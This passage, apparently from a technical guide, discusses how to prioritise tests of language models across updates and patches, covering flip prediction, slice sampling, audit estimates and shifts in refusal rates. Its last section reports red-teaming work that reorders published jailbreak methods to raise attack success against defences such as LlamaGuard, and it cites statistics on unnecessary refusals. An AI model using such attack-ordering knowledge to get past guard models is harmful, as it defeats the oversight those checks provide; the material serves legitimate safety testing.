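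Before the new version runs, the tester has only the old version's records, and the main signal in them is confidence. Confidence is the highest probability the model gave to any option on a multiple-choice question, or the average log probability of the tokens in a written answer. If flips occur mostly where the old version was unsure, the tester can start by rerunning the questions that version got right with the least confidence.

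The table gives the AUROC for separating the old version's successes that became failures after the update from those that stayed successes. The last column uses the new version's confidence, which the tester can get only by running the new version.

| Benchmark | Old confidence, five updates | Old confidence, Llama 2 to 3 | New confidence, five updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74–0.84 | 0.30 | 0.82–0.85 |
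| GPQA | 0.65–0.75 | 0.44 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.54–0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH | 0.55–0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval | 0.44–0.64 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.80 |
| MBPP | 0.48–0.70 | 0.41 | 0.62–0.79 |

The old version's confidence was a useful guide on MMLU-Pro, a weaker one in mathematics, and close to guessing on HumanEval. The HumanEval scores are very uncertain, because each update broke only 10 to 17 of the programs, and all five 95% confidence intervals include 0.5. Still, these results don't justify skipping a coding test just because the old version was confident on it.

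On MMLU-Pro, the relationship reversed for the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The AUROC was 0.30, which means that when Llama 3 missed one of two questions Llama 2 had answered correctly, Llama 2 had been more confident on the missed one about 70% of the time. A tester who first reran the correct answers Llama 2 was least confident in would have done worse than one who picked at random. Sheng and Lu point out that Llama 2 was far weaker than Llama 3 and gave few correct answers to study, but they don't explain the reversal. A large jump in the developer's published scores is therefore a reason to distrust the old version's confidence.

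### Signals that need the new version's output

The new version's confidence predicted flips better than the old version's in most cases. Sheng and Lu then tested whether comparing the two versions improves the prediction further. They fitted one logistic regression to the new version's confidence and another to that confidence plus one extra signal, then measured the difference in AUROC on held-out examples. This guards against crediting a signal that only duplicates the new version's confidence.

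One such signal is likelihood drift:

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}}) - \text{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $y_{\text{new}}$ is the new version's response, and NLL is the average negative log probability that a version assigns to the response's tokens. The drift is large when the new version assigns the response a much higher probability than the old version does. Computing the drift requires access to both models' token probabilities, and both models must divide text into tokens the same way.

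On MATH, likelihood drift raised AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 in three of the five updates and made almost no difference in the other two. On MBPP, it raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.10 in four updates. On HumanEval, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22, and on GSM8K it was usually close to zero. Combining several comparison signals rarely worked better than the best single signal, and which signal was best depended on the task and the update.

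On multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave each option brought AUROC close to 1. This result is trivial, because any new answer that differs from a correct old answer is wrong. Sheng and Lu therefore report this comparison separately.

These signals need the model's output, so they can save only the work of grading it. The study doesn't test how much they would help when a person has to grade each response, because all six benchmarks use automatic grading.

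Flips are harder to catch in live use, because the company does not know which questions the old version would have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUROC of new confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the AUROC of likelihood drift fell only slightly on HumanEval, from 0.80 to 0.76, but fell from 0.75 to 0.63 on MBPP.

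They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Random selection would catch about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by comparison signal | Flips caught by new confidence | Change in accuracy with comparison signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0% | +1.8 points |

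The better signal in each row has a lift of about 3 or 4, which would be good for ranking tests. Using it to decide when to fall back to the old version helped little, because the old version also fails on some requests that the new version would have handled correctly. In the Gemma case, the fallback repaired five programs and broke two. That net gain of three programs out of 164 is the only clear gain in the table. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results.

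Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work that limits the negative flip rate while training the new model, partly by having it imitate the old one. Other methods keep the old model's predictions and choose between the two versions for each input. An outside tester can't use either approach and still needs to find the remaining flips.

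### Refusals across updates

Sheng and Lu studied small models, the newest from April 2025, and none used a reasoning mode. All the tasks had right answers, so the results may not apply to safety failures. For example, a model can stop refusing a request because its developer wanted fewer unnecessary refusals, which has no close parallel in mathematics.

Studies disagree even on whether updates generally make models safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially when comparing models in the same family. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* had people rate the responses of eight releases to the same 726 adversarial prompts, with mixed results.

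| Older and newer release | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused substantially less often. The size of these changes is uncertain because different groups of people rated the two generations. The paper's text also gives lower figures for the older GPT and Claude models than its table does, which would make both changes larger. If the table is right, at least a tenth of the prompts that had failed against the older Claude model worked against the newer one. The share could be higher, because some prompts that worked against the older model may have failed against the newer one.

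Unnecessary refusals also changed in both directions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups and found that unnecessary refusals nearly disappeared in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. On a test about demographic groups, unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, while unsafe responses stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that one version represents its family reasonably well. That may be true of the averages, but the MMLU-Pro results show that hundreds of answers can flip while the average stays stable.

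A model's refusal to answer a particular prompt can vary between releases and between runs. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of pseudo-scientific statements. Models from two families refused to rate an ethnonationalist claim, but the refusal weakened in each family's next release. One version refused on some runs and gave a score of about 17 on others, even at settings meant to remove randomness. A tester who compared a single run of this version with a single run of its successor could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

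*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* provides the clearest evidence of changes within particular kinds of prompt. An automated search for successful attacks on four generations had overall success rates of 21%, 19%, 34% and 12%, in order. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. Misinformation attacks succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2, 80% on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4. A tester who used Gemma 3's results to plan the tests for Gemma 4 would have devoted many of them to cybercrime and found almost no successful attacks.

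These percentages are rough, because the search ran only three times per model and a larger model confirmed just 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The 400 plain harmful requests that the search started from succeeded 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of the time on the four generations. These results suggest that a fixed benchmark would have shown the rise in Gemma 3, although the paper argues that it would miss the rise and fall entirely. The benchmark would still have greatly underestimated how often a determined attacker could succeed.

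These studies suggest that a tester should check each kind of prompt separately after an update, and include harmless prompts that the model might wrongly refuse. None of them predicts which refusals will disappear.

### Testing a few inputs from every group

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works with groups of tests, which they call slices. They applied it to an AI agent that fixes reported software bugs, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 Python projects. Someone who changes the agent's model or prompt wants to know which slices got worse without running all 500 tasks again.

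CASPER uses the old version's logs to compute ten measures of how the agent behaved on each task, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and how much it concentrated its edits on one file. A search algorithm then divides the tasks into slices of 5 to 19 tasks. It looks for slices in which the old version behaved similarly from task to task and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. This produced 52 or 60 slices, depending on the old version.

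Next, the tester runs $K$ tasks from each slice on the new version, where $K$ is between 1 and 4. For each slice $s$, CASPER computes the change in failure rate on those tasks,

$$\Delta FR(s) = \frac{\text{new failures} - \text{old failures}}{K},$$

and the share of the slice that the tester has run. From these two numbers, a classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether the whole slice got worse, improved or stayed the same.

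CASPER also estimates how much the agent's behaviour changed on the tasks the tester ran. A model trained on the old logs converts the ten measures into a score for how likely the agent is to succeed, and CASPER uses the size of the change in that score between versions as its estimate. It ranks slices that probably got worse first, then those that probably improved, then the rest. Within each category, the slices whose scores changed most come first.

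Muse and colleagues tested this on two model changes and two prompt changes. Their score is the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices inspected, so it differs from AUROC. Even a perfect order would score at most about 0.75.

| Change | Tasks solved, old and new | Slices that got worse | Random order | CASPER, one task per slice | CASPER, four tasks per slice |
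|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Opus | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| First prompt change | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In all four cases, some slices got worse, even in the three where the agent solved more tasks overall. CASPER beat random order in every setting, by 8% to 49%. With one task per slice, the ranking requires about a tenth of a full rerun and is only slightly better than random for the model changes. With four tasks per slice, it is clearly better but requires over 40% of a full rerun.

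Two choices make the method look better than it may be in practice. Before scoring, Muse and colleagues removed slices at random until exactly half of those left had got worse, although only 7 of 52 had got worse in the Claude case. They also reported the best of 12 variants for each change. On the Claude change, with three tasks per slice, the variants scored between 0.37 and 0.52, so some did worse than random order, which scored 0.41.

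Random order is also too easy to beat. If the old version failed every task in a slice, that slice can't get worse, so a tester could beat random order by first checking slices where the old version had some successes. A tester could also rank slices by the number of new failures among the tasks already run. Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with either rule. Their results support running a few tests from every slice, but they don't show that the more complicated ranking is worth the extra work.

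Using the method for safety tests would require different measures of behaviour, and refusal is a natural one. In the Gemma study, attacks got past a refusal two to three times as often as they produced something harmful, and both rates rose and fell together across the four generations. A slice where the new version starts answering requests that the old one refused is therefore worth testing more, even if the first answers are harmless. This suggestion is based on only four models, and nobody has tested it as a way of ranking slices.

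### Keeping a fixed regression suite

A regression suite is a set of tests that a developer reruns after every change. A fixed suite contains the same inputs each time, unlike a prioritised sample, so developers can compare its results across versions.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is such a suite for models that write Python. It gives the current model and its possible replacement the same programming tasks, then checks whether the code works, how well it is written, and how much time and memory it uses. GPT-4o produced up to 50% more problems with missing imports and declarations than GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4o-mini was up to 80% worse than GPT-4o on execution time. Fine-tuning a model on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%. A suite that only checks whether the code works would miss some of these regressions, and that lesson still applies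 even though these models are old.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a similar test suite for AI features in fields such as clinical research. The suite combines important everyday tasks with failures that testers have seen before. It runs whenever the company changes the model, the prompt templates or the way the system retrieves documents, or makes a major update to those documents. The tester checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private information and greater bias, but allows the wording to change. Zhou doesn't measure how many regressions the framework catches.

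A fixed suite also misses some failures. Attacks that the search collected against Gemma 3 worked only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while a new search succeeded 12% of the time. A suite made only of old attacks would have made Gemma 4 look safer than it was. Results on old failures are also less informative if the developer trained the new version on those prompts.

### Dividing the budget after an update

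With the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts, 200 old failures and a budget of 1,000 runs, the tester could start with a fixed suite of 300 prompts. The suite would contain the 200 old failures and 100 prompts on which the old version behaved well and a regression would be serious. Those 100 should include both harmful requests that the old version refused and harmless ones that it answered.

The tester could then divide the rest of the pool into 60 slices by subject and type of request and run five random prompts from each, for another 300 runs. If half of a slice's prompts now fail, five runs will include at least one failure 97% of the time. If only 2% fail, the chance is about 10%. Five runs per slice will therefore usually detect a large regression but miss rare failures. Where even a rare failure would be serious, the tester should run more prompts from the slice and include some known to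 be difficult.

The remaining 400 runs should go mainly to slices with new failures or clear changes in behaviour. For questions with a short list of possible answers, the tester can start with the ones the old version was least confident about, unless the update was very large. For code and open-ended requests, the evidence for that order is too weak to rely on.

When the result for a prompt in an important area appears to change after an update, the prompt needs several more runs on both versions, since the old version may also have failed it some of the time. For a hosted model, this is only possible while the company still offers the old version, so the tester should do it soon after the release or save results from repeated runs of the old version beforehand.

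The tester can also use the random prompts from each slice to check the old failure predictor, by scoring them with it and seeing whether the failures still tend to rank near the top. However, 300 prompts may contain too few failures to be sure. If the failures no longer rank near the top, the tester should not use the old ranking to allocate the remaining runs. Either way, the new results should be added to the predictor's training data immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled retraining.

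## Patching the failures found and sampling the inputs skipped

When testing finds failures, the developer usually patches the model, for example by training it further on the failing prompts. The tester uses the ranking to choose which prompts to run, so the patch mostly removes failures near the top of the ranking. The same ranking then predicts the patched model's failures less accurately.

### The pesticide paradox

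Software testers have known a version of this problem for decades as the pesticide paradox. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) stated as a law that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't catch. The name compares these bugs to insects that survive a pesticide.

Beizer concluded that test suites become less effective over time. Programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits to avoid them, so good feedback makes a suite lose effectiveness faster. Training a model on its reported failures has the same effect more directly. Beizer also warned that a team with no record of its bugs can't know how much less effective its suite has become, and may ship a thoroughly tested release that does worse than any before it.

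Testers still learn this idea in their basic training. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course outline for an international testing certificate, lists "Tests wear out" among its seven principles and advises testers to change old tests and write new ones. It makes an exception for automated regression testing, where repeating the same tests is useful. A fixed suite of old failures falls under that exception because it is meant to catch those failures if they return.

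### What a patch does to the worked example

Beizer's law is not quantitative, but the example of 10,000 prompts shows how large the effect can be. The tester ran the top 1,000 prompts and found 160 of the 200 failures. Suppose the patch fixes 90% of those 160 and none of the 40 the tester missed. Suppose it also breaks 60 prompts that used to pass, spread evenly over the pool, so about six are in the top 1,000 and 54 are among the rest.

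The top 1,000 prompts now contain 16 old failures and six new ones, and the other 9,000 contain 94. The table compares this narrow patch with a broad one that also fixes 90% of the unseen failures.

| | Before the patch | Narrow patch | Broad patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the top 1,000 | 160 | 22 | 22 |
| Failures in the other 9,000 | 40 | 94 | 58 |
| All failures | 200 | 116 | 80 |
| Recall at 1,000 runs | 80% | 19% | 28% |

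On a rerun of the top 1,000 prompts, failures fell by 86% with either patch. Over the whole pool, they fell by 42% with the narrow patch and by 60% with the broad one. The rerun therefore greatly overstates the improvement from both patches and doesn't show that the broad one worked better.

With the narrow patch, the old ranking still has a lift of 1.9, but 16 of the 22 failures in its top 1,000 are prompts the tester already knew about. Only about 0.7% of the other 840 prompts in the top 1,000 now fail, compared with 1.0% of the prompts the tester skipped, so the tester is now more likely to find new failures among the skipped prompts.

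The drop in recall is not necessarily bad. Medical researchers have seen the same problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to a warning by giving fluids and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reports that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, its use may have helped patients.

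The example contains both kinds of drop. If the narrow patch had broken nothing, recall would have fallen from 80% to 29%, with 16 of the 56 remaining failures in the top 1,000. It actually fell to 19%, so most of the drop comes from successful repairs. If the broad patch had broken nothing, recall would have stayed at 80%, so the whole drop after that patch comes from new failures. Low recall after a patch is a reason to replace the ranking, but it is weak evidence about whether the patch was good.

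### Labels that exist only where the tester looked

The tester can't calculate any of these recall figures from the ranked runs alone, because nobody has run the other 9,000 prompts on the patched model. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. Observers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases them, and judges don't release people at random.

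A closely related problem in medicine is called "verification bias", a term that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests. Suppose doctors order a definitive test only for patients who test positive on a cheaper one. The cheaper test then appears to miss nobody, because patients who test negative never get the definitive test. In the same way, a tester who counts only the failures found in the top 1,000 would give the ranking a recall of 100%.

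*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem from work for a small-loans company. When loan officers had approved a loan, the repayment record showed whether an AI system would have been right to refuse it, but when they had refused a loan that the AI system would have approved, there was no repayment record. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only calculate the results as if all of those refused applicants had repaid, and then as if none had. For the patched model, this method gives a range of 22 to 9,022 failures.

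Retraining the failure predictor on such labels can make matters worse. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer chooses by drawing a coloured ball from an urn, and each crime found adds a ball of that district's colour. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second should get about 52% of the visits, but in the model it eventually gets all of them. Even when the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

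Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, dividing police visits between the two districts with the most recorded crime. The top district should have received 57% of the visits, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. An AI developer who adds users' complaints to the test results can expect a similar partial improvement at best, because users notice some kinds of failure more than others.

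In the urn model, finding a crime doesn't make the next one less likely, whereas a patch reduces failures where the tester looked. A predictor retrained after the patch can learn that failures there have become less likely. It still has no new labels for the prompts that nobody ran, so it can't learn which of them to rank higher.

The tester has one advantage over someone studying bail decisions, because the ranking depends only on scores the tester can look up, while a judge may act on impressions that no record contains. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. They propose filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. The equivalent here would be to count a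 prompt as a pass because it used to pass reliably, but a patch can change whether it still passes.

Such corrections are especially hard to apply when only the top 1,000 prompts are tested. They give extra weight to cases that had little chance of selection, but a prompt ranked 5,000th had no chance at all. The tester can fix this by also running some prompts at random. That is easier for a tester than for a judge or a lender, because running a random prompt in a test environment puts no one's money or safety at risk.

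### Is it better to retrain on prioritised failures?

Despite the feedback loop, patching the prioritised failures can leave fewer failures than patching only those found at random. A random 1,000 prompts would contain about 20 failures. A narrow patch based on these would fix 18 of them, but if it also broke 60 other prompts, the model would end up with 242 failures, more than it started with. The prioritised patch left 116. A patch based on fewer failures might break fewer prompts, but it would have to break fewer than 18 to improve the model.

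If patches are broad, the advantage of prioritising shrinks. A patch that fixes 90% of all failures leaves the same 80 failures whether it was based on 160 examples or 20. A random sample might even lead to a broader patch, because its failures come from the whole pool. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether prioritised failures make better training data, and nearly all of those so far have used small image classifiers.

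Evidence from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), Byun, Sharma and colleagues trained four classifiers on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on a newer one. They then retrained each classifier with 600 extra images, chosen at random or by one of five rankings. Random images raised the most accurate classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 97.5%, and ranked images raised it to 98.0–98.4%. The least accurate classifier rose from 72.9% to 90.6% with random images and to 87.6–92.0% with ranked ones.

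The rankings helped the two better classifiers consistently and the two weaker ones only sometimes. Byun and colleagues suggest that good models gain more from unusual cases and poor models from ordinary ones, but they ran no significance tests because retraining many times required too many resources. For all four classifiers, adding any 600 new images mattered at least as much as choosing them well, and for the weaker two it mattered far more.

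In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) improved on ranking by uncertainty alone by selecting images that were both uncertain and different from one another, because many wrong predictions share a single underlying cause. They retrained six classifiers with 300 selected images and tested them on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered pictures. On average, this achieved 38% of the gain from retraining on the altered pictures themselves, compared with 30–32% for three rival methods. The comparison didn't include retraining on randomly chosen images, so it shows that variety helps but not that prioritising images beats choosing them at random. Shared causes are also the best reason to hope that a patch will work beyond the failures already found, since fixing a cause should also repair the unseen failures it produces.

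More recent results are mixed. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, used images altered to fool a classifier. They trained a small copy of the classifier, made many slightly damaged versions of the copy, and prioritized the images for which the damage changed the copy's output. Retraining on these images raised accuracy more than retraining on random ones in 16 of 24 settings. Selecting images by DeepGini, the standard uncertainty score, did worse than random selection in 16 of the 24.

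In one setting, retraining on the images that DeepGini chose lowered accuracy by 31.8 points, while retraining on random images raised it by 8.7. Rahman and Eisty's own method lowered accuracy in three settings, by up to 27.6 points. Their figures need some caution because a few of the reported fault detection rates are above 1, the maximum possible value. Even so, the results are a reason not to retrain a model only on its hardest inputs.

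*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) also found that selecting inputs for retraining at random can work better than specialised selection methods when the new data differ from the original training data. It recommends choosing diverse inputs when the budget is large.

These experiments measured accuracy on tasks where failures were common, and none involved a language model or a safety patch. They support patching the failures that prioritised testing finds, as long as the training data also include varied and ordinary prompts. The developer has to test the patch on prompts that were not used to make it to find out whether it was broad or narrow.

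### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of the inputs that the ranking would have skipped. In the example, the tester draws 200 of the 9,000 skipped prompts at random and runs them on the patched model. Each skipped prompt had a 1 in 45 chance of being drawn, so each failure in the sample stands for 45 failures among the skipped prompts.

The general rule is to divide each failure by the chance that the tester would run it:

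$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i\in T}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $T$ is the set of prompts tested, $y_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ fails and 0 if it passes, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that prompt $i$ had of being in $T$. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator after a 1952 paper on surveys. The top 1,000 prompts have $\pi_i=1$, because the tester runs all of them. The skipped prompts have $\pi_i=1/45$.

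Ensign and colleagues repaired their policing model with a variant of this rule. If the officer goes to one district 90% of the time, the model discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. With this change, the urn settled at the correct shares. The repair assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts. An audit similarly assumes that the grader is about equally accurate on audited prompts and top-ranked ones.

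With 94 failures among the skipped prompts, the tester can expect to find about two in the audit sample. The estimated total would then be 22 + 2 × 45 = 112 failures, close to the true 116, and the estimated recall would be 20%. But the estimated total has a standard error of about 64. It would be 67 if the sample contained one failure and 157 if it contained three.

The sample may also contain no failures at all. The chance of that is

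$$\left(1-\frac{200}{9{,}000}\right)^{94}\approx 12\%.$$

An audit that finds no failures therefore doesn't show that the skipped prompts have none. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the number of failures is then three times the weight, here 3 × 45 = 135. The tester could rule out 200 failures among the skipped prompts, but could not rule out 94, or show that there were fewer than the 40 present before the patch.

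An audit of 200 runs also can't reliably distinguish a narrow patch from a broad one. With the broad patch, the skipped prompts contain 58 failures, and the audit would find 1.3 of them on average, with a 27% chance of finding none. Auditing 800 prompts would roughly halve the standard error, to about 31, but the estimates for the two patches would still often overlap.

The tester can give some skipped prompts a better chance of being sampled than others, as long as every prompt has some chance and the tester records what it was. Suppose the tester runs 100 of the next 1,000 prompts in the ranking and 100 of the remaining 8,000. Each failure found in the first group then counts as 10, and each one found in the second counts as 80. If the old failures follow the bell curves assumed earlier, about 21 of the 40 unseen ones are in the first group. After the narrow patch, this audit would find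 3.5 failures on average instead of 2.1, but the standard error would rise from 64 to 74 because each failure found in the second group adds 80 to the estimate.

The random prompts that a tester runs from each slice after an update can serve as an audit in the same way. If the tester runs five prompts from each slice, a failure counts ten times in a slice of 50 prompts and a hundred times in a slice of 500. Without these weights, the small slices would have too much influence on the total.

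### Dividing runs between finding and measuring

Finding failures and estimating how many remain call for different samples. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics* recommends surprising inputs for finding a classifier's faults and diverse ones for estimating its accuracy. It suggests that one method gave poor accuracy estimates because it selected too many inputs that the model misclassified.

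In the worked example, before any patch, running the top 1,000 prompts and 200 random others finds about 161 failures, while running 1,200 random prompts finds about 24, so prioritised testing is clearly the better way to start. If the total were kept at 1,000 by replacing the prompts ranked 801 to 1,000 with the 200 random ones, testing would miss about eight failures and find about one in their place.

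The choice is different after the narrow patch. The table compares four ways to use 1,200 runs on the patched model, again assuming bell curves for the old failures.

| How the tester spends 1,200 runs | Failures found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 again, 200 random others | 24 | 64 |
| 160 old failures, next 840 in the ranking, 200 random others | 42 | 57 |
| 160 old failures, 1,040 random others | 27 | 29 |
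| 1,200 random prompts | 14 | 29 |

Rerunning the whole top 1,000 is a poor plan because 840 of those prompts passed before and are no more likely than average to fail now. A tester can instead rerun only the 160 old failures and use the other 840 runs on prompts from further down the ranking or on random prompts. Going further down the ranking finds the most failures. Running random prompts gives a much better estimate and still finds slightly more failures than rerunning the top 1,000.

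The advantage of going further down the ranking depends on the patch being narrow and new failures being spread evenly. After the broad patch, the first three plans would find 23, 24 and 23 failures, so the tester might as well choose the one that gives the best measurements. If a patch against dangerous medical answers makes the model refuse harmless medical questions, the new failures will be close to the old ones, and prompts near the top of the ranking that used to pass will be worth running again.

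Since the tester doesn't know in advance how widely a patch will change the model's behavior, a reasonable compromise is to rerun the old failures, then split the remaining runs about evenly between the next prompts in the ranking and a random sample of the rest. If the random prompts cause failures nearly as often as the ranked ones, the tester should shift more runs to random prompts until there are enough new labels to retrain the predictor. If the team is about to publish a failure rate, most of the runs should be random.

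The retrained predictor should use the weights too, so that its training data resemble the whole pool and not just the part the old ranking favoured. But with only two or three audit failures, each counted 45 times, the predictor could learn little more than the wording of those prompts. It is safer to limit the weights in training at first and use the full weights for the estimate.

As with any other test, once the developer has trained the model on the audited prompts, a good result on them shows only that the training worked. The tester should therefore finish the estimate before handing over the failures for patching, and draw a new audit sample for the next version.

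## Ranking tests when attacks and defences change

A tester who ranks a fixed pool of prompts assumes that the pool resembles what attackers will send. Researchers use the word "adaptation" for three different ways this assumption can fail. The mix of jailbreaks in circulation can shift as people share new ones and forget old ones, which is input shift. A developer can add a filter or other defence that changes which prompts succeed, which is concept drift. An attacker can also study the defence and write prompts to get past it. Recent labels help a lot when the mix shifts, moderately when a developer adds a defence, and least when an attacker watches the refusals and responds to them.

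### The mix of jailbreaks in circulation

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes less accurate. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023, trained a small language model to tell them apart using the first month's data, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

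The dates are partly reconstructed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 human-written templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. To estimate the mix on each day, the researchers drew ten templates, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing votes, and paired each draw with a harmful request.

Retraining every week almost removed the decline. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining worked equally well whether people or the detector itself labelled the new prompts. The templates changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks and learn from them.

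Self-labelling no longer helped when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month and was retrained every two months. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the same as a detector that was never updated. With human labels on the same schedule, it caught 99.6%. Retraining only on the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about, to save money, worked slightly worse than not retraining at all.

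Self-labelling looks safer on this dataset than it would be in ordinary use, because about one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 0.5% of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about half of those labels would be wrong.

New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tried two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data. Of those that got a harmful response, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful response, swaps in ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. This method works better on unfamiliar wording because it tests the model's responses, but it requires extra runs.

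Piet and colleagues built a detector of malicious prompts, not a failure predictor. They assume that the chatbot is fixed, that whether a prompt is malicious never changes, and that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. A failure predictor can't safely label its own training data after the target model is updated, because it would label new prompts according to what the old version got wrong. Testers should still apply one lesson from the detector, which is to keep adding recent prompts to the pool even when the target model hasn't changed.

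### A new defence changes which attacks work

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much a new defence changes a ranking of attacks. The researchers ranked 30 published jailbreak methods by how often each had worked on 50 harmful requests. They then made up to five attempts at each request in a separate set, starting from the top of the ranking and stopping at the first success.

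They did this on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5.2, and repeated it on GPT-5.2 with three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the user's actual request. SmoothLLM makes several altered copies of a prompt and compares the model's responses to them. LlamaGuard is a separate model that flags harmful content.

The researchers also tried three ways of changing the order. In the first, GPT-4o rearranges the attacks for each request, given their old success rates and a description of how each works. The second, Thompson sampling (explained below), revises the order using results from earlier requests. The third combines GPT-4o's order with those results. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

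| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Old ranking | GPT-4o's order | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o's order plus results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 79% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62.2% | 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 54.8% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 19% | 28% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

With the old ranking, attack success fell from 77% with no defence to 19% with LlamaGuard. The best order tested reached 34.6% against LlamaGuard using the same 30 attacks, so at least 15.6 points of the 58-point drop came from trying the wrong attacks first. Part of the improvement could come from fitting the order to each request, which the old ranking never did, but the same method gained only 2.8 points when there was no defence.

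A tester who kept the old ranking would overstate how good the defence is, reporting that LlamaGuard stops three quarters of the successful attacks. With the best order in both conditions, attack success falls from 79.8% to 34.6%, a reduction of 57%.

The attack at the top of the old ranking dropped out of the top ten once LlamaGuard was in place, and the one in seventh place became the most effective. The fourth and fifth attempts in the old order added no successes. With Backtranslation, the old order mostly delayed successes. Its first attempt succeeded on 12% of requests, against 39% for the best method, but after five attempts the gap was only five percentage points.

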